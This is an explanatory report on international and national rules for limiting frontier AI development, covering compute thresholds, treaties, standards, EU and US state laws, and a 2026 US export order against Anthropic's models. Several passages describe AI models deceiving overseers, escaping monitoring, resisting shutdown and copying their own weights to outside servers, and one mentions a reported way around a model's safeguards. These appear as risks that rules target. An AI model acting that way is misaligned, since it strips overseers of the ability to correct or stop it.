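# International Limits on AI Development: What Rules Exist, and the Case For and Against Regulating AI to Keep Humans in Charge

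## What counts as a standard, a binding rule and a limit

International limits on AI development are rules by which states would jointly stop or delay the making of certain AI models. They concern general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as summarising a contract, writing code or operating a computer. Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The US government now also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, but people who want to ban superintelligence mean the narrower thing. Governments discussed the risks of frontier models at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Who should set rules for these models and how strict the rules should be remain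 open questions.

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of loose terms such as "regulation" and "AI taking over". One person who calls for regulation has in mind a testing manual that nobody has to follow, while another has in mind a treaty with inspectors.

### How a frontier model is made

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some dangerous material. They then pre-train the model, a neural network that is in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training software runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised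 chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. This stage has traditionally needed less computing and more human labour than training the base model. Developers then add filters, web access and other tools, which together with the model form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on the model GPT-5.

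A company may use an AI system internally before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on the governance of internal deployment, defines this as deployment within the company that develops the system. Internal deployment matters because developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, so one model helps to build the next, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Outsiders see little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares the situation with medicines, where a company must file trial protocols with the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, well before the drug is on sale.

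A developer can release a model with closed or open weights. If the weights are closed, users reach the model through the developer's own service, and the developer can change or withdraw it. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, and no one can recall the copies. After release, a bank or hospital might use the model, or another developer might modify it.

A rule can attach at any of these points, and the choice decides what the rule leaves alone.

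| Stage | A rule that could attach there | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No training on instructions for making pathogens | Whatever the model learns from permitted data |
| Pre-training | A ceiling on computing, or a licence before a large run | Improvements that come later, in post-training |
| Post-training | Stop if the model reaches a stated level of ability | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
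| Internal use | Report what the company uses the model for | What customers do with it after release |
| Release | Test the model before the public gets access | Months of internal use before that date |
| Use by others | A person must be able to override the system's decision | Everything that happens inside the developer |

Only some of these are limits on development, meaning rules that stop or delay the making of a model. The computing ceiling is one, but the release test isn't, because a company whose model fails the test still has the model on its servers. Some duties begin during development without limiting it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act date the start of a model's life to the large pre-training run. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but it can continue training.

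### Training compute and the example model

A ceiling on pre-training needs a unit. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that developers split text into. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, roughly a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

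Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities. The approximation is close for a real model of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

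One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the typical share for large training runs on its method page, *Estimation*. At 40%, the example model needs a little over a million chip-days, or 16,000 such chips for about 66 days. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the share of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, because developers guard their chip logs less closely than their designs.

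The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count is harder and can change the result considerably. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the example model had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, training it on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the original figure and well under the EU's threshold. To decide whether a model crosses that threshold, the European Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. It also accepts estimates within 30%, so if a developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5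 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25.

Modifications by other people raise the same problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a very large amount of compute for fine-tuning.

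The main reason for counting operations is that a developer can work out the number before the training run begins, when there is no model to test. People worry about what a model can do, and the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for that. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, as developers get more out of later training and out of letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A capability threshold is an alternative that uses a measured level of ability as the point at which a stated duty or limit begins. This is closer to the actual concern, but it requires an existing model and tests good enough to find what that model can do.

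### One requirement in four forms

Suppose everyone agrees that developers should test a frontier model before release. That requirement could take at least four legal forms.

A **technical standard** for testing AI models is a published specification of which abilities to test, how many attempts to allow and how to record the results. A committee under a standards body writes it, typically made up of engineers from companies, universities and public agencies. The standard is not legally binding by itself, but a developer that ignores it may lose a certificate, or a customer who insists on one. If a contract requires the developer to follow the standard, the customer can sue, but the legal duty then comes from the contract.

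A company can instead write the sentence itself and publish it as a **voluntary commitment**. Governments make such promises too, sometimes in joint announcements with companies. The company can usually revise the text when it likes. If it releases an untested model, it faces bad press and may lose some staff and customers. Where consumer law allows, a regulator might pursue it for misleading the public, but no court can order the tests on the basis of the promise alone.

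A **statute** is passed by a legislature, which often leaves the details to a regulator. It binds every company it covers, including those that lobbied against it, and commonly applies to foreign companies that sell in the country. Depending on the powers in the law, the regulator can demand documents, order a model off the market or impose a fine, and the company can challenge these actions in court. A statute's weakness is that it doesn't bind a laboratory that neither operates nor sells in the country.

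A **treaty** is negotiated by governments and binds the states that join it. Companies normally have no duty under it until their own state passes a statute to carry it out. If a developer in a member state skips tests the treaty requires, the other members have a complaint against that state for failing to make its companies comply. Depending on the treaty's text, they may be able to demand consultations, go to arbitration, or suspend benefits they had granted in return. No world police force exists to enforce treaties, and most treaties let a state leave after giving notice.

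Of the four, statutes and treaties are binding rules, because a breach has legal consequences. Whether a rule is binding is separate from whether it is international. A national statute is binding but applies only within one country. Engineers all over the world may follow a standard that none of them is legally required to follow. An international limit of the kind its advocates want has to be both binding and international, and it has to apply to the making of the model. A treaty that only required testing before release wouldn't qualify, even if every state had joined it.

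In practice these forms depend on each other. A treaty could oblige states to require tests, a statute could put the duty on companies, and a standard could supply the method. The EU already layers its rules this way below the treaty level. Companies may choose whether to sign a code of practice, but if the authorities have judged the code adequate, signing and following it is a straightforward way to show compliance with the statute. According to the European Commission, a company that declines must show its compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. Whether such a code is voluntary seems to depend on how burdensome it is to decline.

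### Two ways for people to lose their say

What are all these rules supposed to prevent? Two quite different things go under the name of AI overpowering humans.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The systems must have sufficient abilities, for instance to plan over long periods, deceive their overseers and copy themselves to other computers. They must tend to use those abilities against human control, either because someone directs them to or because training has given them goals that nobody intended. And people must have deployed them with enough access to do harm. A rule can target any of these conditions, which is why proposals range from ceilings on training to restrictions on what an AI system may connect to.

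Gradual disempowerment is the slow transfer of decisions and influence from people to AI systems, without any single act of takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the source of the term, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. You can buy a coffee because many farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because you earn wages yourself. If AI does the work more cheaply, businesses need fewer of those workers, and you may lose the wages you would have spent on coffee. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for policies that help them replace more. Firms that keep a person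 in every decision also lose business to those that don't.

This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also allow that people might remain wealthy, through capital ownership or state payments, while steadily losing influence over the economy. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used "loss of control" both for cases in which AI systems work to undermine human control, which it called "active", and for cases in which they don't, which it called "passive". Below, "loss of control" means only the active kind.

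The example model is honest and follows instructions, so evaluators testing it before release find no deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. A ministry then lets it decide benefit claims, a bank lets it decide loans, and a few years later neither employs anyone who could do the job without it. Nobody has broken the testing rule, and the test could not have detected this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues write more generally that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from risk analysis. Because there is no single agent or defining event, much of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

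Conversely, a law that gives every loan applicant the right to a human decision does nothing to stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server during internal use. A ceiling on development would probably help somewhat with both problems, since weaker models are worse at evading people and at replacing them, but offices and ministries could still adopt the models that already exist.

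Not everyone accepts gradual disempowerment as a sound category. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the main accounts and objects that such scenarios, despite their differences, all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who rejects that assumption, or who thinks people will notice and push back, may still take loss of control seriously. It is also possible to take gradual disempowerment seriously while doubting loss of control.

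There are three main positions on what states should do. Advocates of prohibition want an international agreement that bans building superintelligence. Advocates of conditional limits want development to stop at agreed thresholds until developers meet stated safety conditions. Opponents of international limits want national law, existing law and company practice to govern AI, with no international ceiling on development.

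## International treaties and technical standards for AI

International committees have published dozens of technical standards for AI, and Chinese and American delegates vote on the same drafts. States have negotiated only one binding treaty specifically about AI, and by September 2026 it had not entered into force. The treaty, the technical standards and the declarations from a series of AI summits do not limit how capable a model may be.

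### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council's members drafted the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. A framework convention sets out broad principles and lets states decide how to carry them out. The committee that studied the options in 2020 saw advantages in this approach because detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules could hold back innovation.

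The convention has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, a state must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws are already sufficient need not pass new ones. The last two principles have weaker wording. States must promote reliability only "as appropriate", and for safe innovation they are merely called on to allow supervised environments for testing new systems.

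The procedural duties are more concrete. Suppose a state has joined the treaty and one of its ministries lets the example model decide benefit claims. The state would have to make sure that the ministry documents the system, and that rejected claimants get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Where appropriate, it would also have to require testing before the system's first use and after any significant change.

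It is less certain that a human would look at the claim again. Early drafts gave people a right to human review, but negotiators had dropped it by July 2023. They met in confidence, so outsiders can't tell which governments wanted it removed. The final text requires "adequate" oversight suited to the context, which could include human review but doesn't guarantee it.

The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, such as the bank that uses the same model for loans, each state must "address" the risks but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

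Only three of these declarations appear on the Dutch Treaty Database's page for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway and the EU will apply the principles and duties to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name them.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, expects the convention to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. "Exempts" may be too strong, since every state that joins must address private companies' activities in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. But each state decides in the first instance what is enough, and private companies build most frontier models.

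### What the convention leaves out

For frontier models, the convention's exclusions matter more than its principles. It does not cover national defence, and states discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

The third exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The example model's pre-training run would almost certainly fall outside the convention, because a model still in training isn't yet affecting anyone's rights.

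Internal use of the finished model is harder to classify because the convention doesn't define "available for use." One could argue that the model is already available for use by the company's staff. Even if the exclusion applies, states must still exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research.

Article 16(4) is the closest the convention comes to a prohibition. Each state must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe calls these possible "red lines" in its summary. The convention does not list any uses that states must ban, so each state decides which uses to ban, if any. The article also covers only uses of AI, so a state could comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model of any size.

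### Who has signed and who has joined

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

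Signing expresses support, but a signatory becomes a party only by ratifying. The European Parliament consented to ratification on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May. In September it was still the only party, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

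The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member state. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. Even if all four ratified in October 2026, it wouldn't bind anyone until 1 February 2027.

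China has not signed the convention and currently cannot. Only the EU, Council of Europe members and states that helped draft the convention may sign it, and China did not take part in the drafting. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but every existing party has to agree. China's absence is a serious weakness in any plan to base limits on frontier AI development on this treaty, because Chinese companies are among the main developers.

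Few of the governments that signed the convention have ratified it. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, offers an explanation in an analysis summarised by Portfolio. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mostly as a signal. Governments get the reputation of supporting the first binding AI treaty as soon as they sign. Signing legally obliges them to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't force them to rewrite their laws.

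Some of the delay may be ordinary parliamentary business. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member governments that would begin once the convention was in force. It could develop shared expectations about what the vague articles mean, and a government may not want to accept those while its competitors stay out. The EU's decision was easier because it had already passed the AI Act and could carry out most of the convention through it. If that explanation is right, the one ratification so far is weak evidence of whether states would accept new duties.

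The Conference would have modest powers. Each party would report to it within two years of joining, and it could make recommendations. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each would appoint its own domestic body to oversee compliance, and there would be no international inspectors or fines. A party could leave at any time, and its withdrawal would take effect a little over three months later. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, so states could in principle add one on frontier models. Every party would have to accept any amendment to the convention itself.

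### How committees make technical standards

Engineers, rather than diplomats, write technical standards. The most important committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in 2017. ISO and IEC are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, such as the American National Standards Institute and the Standardization Administration of China.

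A new standard starts as a proposal from a national member or another committee. If enough members support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, and the members comment on it. Each country then casts one formal vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After any further corrections, ISO and IEC publish the text and sell copies. The process often takes about three years, which is a long time in frontier AI.

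Most of SC 42's output is groundwork. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines terms, and ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing risk. The standard that companies advertise is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard.

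An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must write an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and records of how a system behaves. The organisation selects the controls that apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

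A company that wants a certificate for an ISO standard hires an independent certification firm, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. A national accreditation body usually oversees the firm. The firm's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

If the developer of the example model holds such a certificate, a customer knows that an outsider has found that its procedures meet the standard and that staff appear to follow them. This is useful because a company with no record of who approved a release is a riskier choice than one with that record. The customer should also check which products and offices the certificate covers, since the company can choose a narrow scope.

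An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a company's model is safe, or that the auditors tested it. The standard has no pass mark for deception, hacking or resistance to shutdown, and it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A certified developer could train a model with ten times the compute and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own risk procedure first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 and has since released several more capable models, which the standard was never meant to prevent.

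### Standards with a legal effect in Europe

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. National bodies vote on these standards, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

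JTC 21, whose standards are voluntary, missed its original deadline of April 2025. Companies then faced legal duties without the detailed methods they had expected to use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, citing the missing standards. The European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 as part of a wider package, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

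These standards cover what a high-risk system must have before it goes on the European market, including risk management, record-keeping and a way for people to oversee it. They do not limit frontier models. A bank's loan software would need these things, but the company that trained the underlying model could still make the next one as capable as it liked.

### ITU and IEEE

The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, calls its standards Recommendations. Much of its AI work concerns particular applications, such as machine learning in telephone networks and ways to check whether a video is authentic. It also runs the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. Almost every state belongs to the ITU, including China and the United States, so it reaches more countries than the Council of Europe does, but its experts have mostly focused on making equipment work together.

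IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Its standards are voted on by the people or companies that join a ballot, rather than by countries, and a draft needs approval from three-quarters of them. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes how to take ethical concerns into account when designing a system, and IEEE 7001, from the same year, defines testable levels of transparency. IEEE 7009, from 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems. It is relevant to concerns about loss of control, but it doesn't cover when engineers should refrain from building a system.

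### Principles and summit declarations

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They address human control more directly than most of the technical standards do. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. In 2019, the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the original version. UNESCO's members, which then numbered 193 and did not include the United States, adopted a longer recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Under it, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Neither the OECD principles nor the UNESCO recommendation is binding, and neither sets a threshold at which development should stop.

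The early AI summits came closer to addressing capability. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, but they did not promise to stop at those thresholds. China attended but did not sign the Seoul statement.

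The Paris summit in February 2025 produced a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the thresholds. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. In his speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

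The United States again signed the summit declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration dealt largely with access to AI, its economic benefits and voluntary cooperation, which are easier to agree on than a limit on AI development. The UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI are forums for evidence and discussion, with no power to impose such a limit.

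The instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Legal force | Parties or participants | Stage of development covered | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force as of September 2026 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Mainly release and use; most earlier research is excluded | None; states must consider bans on certain uses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with optional certification | Any organisation | All stages, through the organisation's own procedures | None |
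| CEN-CENELEC standards for the EU AI Act | Voluntary; presumption of compliance once the EU cites them | European national bodies vote; companies choose whether to follow | Design, release and use of high-risk systems | None |
| ITU Recommendations on AI | Voluntary unless a state makes them law | Nearly all states belong to the ITU | Mostly particular applications | None |
| IEEE 7000 series | Voluntary standards | Any organisation | Mainly system design | None |
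| OECD principles | Non-binding | OECD members, the EU and other adherents | All stages | None; people should be able to override or decommission harmful systems |
| UNESCO recommendation | Non-binding | 193 member states at adoption | All stages | None; life-and-death decisions should generally stay with people |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Political statements | Different signatories each time; the US and UK declined in Paris | Frontier models at first, broader subjects later | None; the Seoul ministers agreed to work on risk thresholds |

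## National and regional laws on frontier AI

The binding rules on frontier developers come mainly from the EU, three American states and China. Most require developers to document their models, assess the risks and report accidents, and a few let a regulator take a model off the market. The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 it used export law to cut off access to a company's newest models, a more drastic step than any of these regulators had taken. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models either, and its government had not introduced a bill for one by autumn 2026.

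### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose abilities and reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. Lawmakers chose that figure to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which noted that only a handful of companies made them at the time.

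The example model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act, developers are expected to know whether a model will cross the threshold before training is complete.

The developer can then contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it would have to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. So the mixture-of-experts version of the example model, which falls below the threshold, could still face the full set of duties.

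Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lists duties that apply to every general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack.

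A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also agree to report serious security breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside server.

One commitment in the code covers development. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles a conditional limit, but each company writes and applies its own criteria for "acceptable". The Commission can challenge a poor assessment, but it has no official list of abilities at which training must stop.

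The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

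The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Commission can withdraw a model only if someone is offering it in the EU. If a company trained the example model in Texas and used it only to speed up its own research there, the Commission would have little basis for acting. These limits are somewhat at odds with the Commission's view that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run. The most likely reading is that a developer planning to sell in Europe must consider risks during training, but the Commission can't order it to stop the run.

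The EU's 2026 omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament approved in June, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan software. Those duties, which include human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the EU currently regulates the company that trained the model more closely than the bank that uses it to decide loans.

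### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires transparency. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The example model used a little over a third of California's threshold, so its developer would have no obligations under the act for that model.

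A successor trained with four times the compute would be covered. Its developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model. It would also have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

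Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, which most laws don't cover. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. SB 53 therefore makes the framework legally enforceable, when it would otherwise be a voluntary commitment. But the developer writes the framework and can later weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. No official can use SB 53 to stop a training run or block a release.

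California enacted two laws on outside checks on AI in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 let developers seek voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies, and AB 1405 created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to get a licence to train models.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's, with the same 10^26 threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

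Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. These address a weakness in the California model, where the state mostly has to trust a company's account of its own procedures. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a promised test. It may also be able to find that the test was too easy, depending on the audit standard.

The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws in general. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and created a task force to challenge them in court. By May 2026 the department's review had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and states were still legislating.

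### Voluntary review in Washington

In late 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no statute replaced it.

Trump issued his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports, but Trump put off signing it because he was worried about competition from China. The final order rules out using the review scheme as authority for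 mandatory licensing, expressly including licences for "development".

The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cybersecurity abilities to decide which ones the review covers. In August the White House discussed the detailed framework with a few large companies but declined to publish it. The public still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" got early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the example model would be covered.

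Secrecy is partly justified here because a published list of dangerous hacking skills would help attackers, but a small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports another concern from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

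### The export order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order on voluntary review, the government imposed a mandatory restriction. A Commerce Department letter to Anthropic barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers within hours.

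The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce can send one without consulting the public first. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

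The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't determine which side is right.

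The legal basis is also disputed. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say a customer who types a question and gets an answer has received the technology, because the customer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access alone was not a release.

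Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rule doesn't treat giving a foreigner the program as a release.

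Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

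At least one customer sued, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It had already said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Other developers now know what may happen if they refuse an official request, which makes it harder to believe that the June order's "voluntary" review is voluntary.

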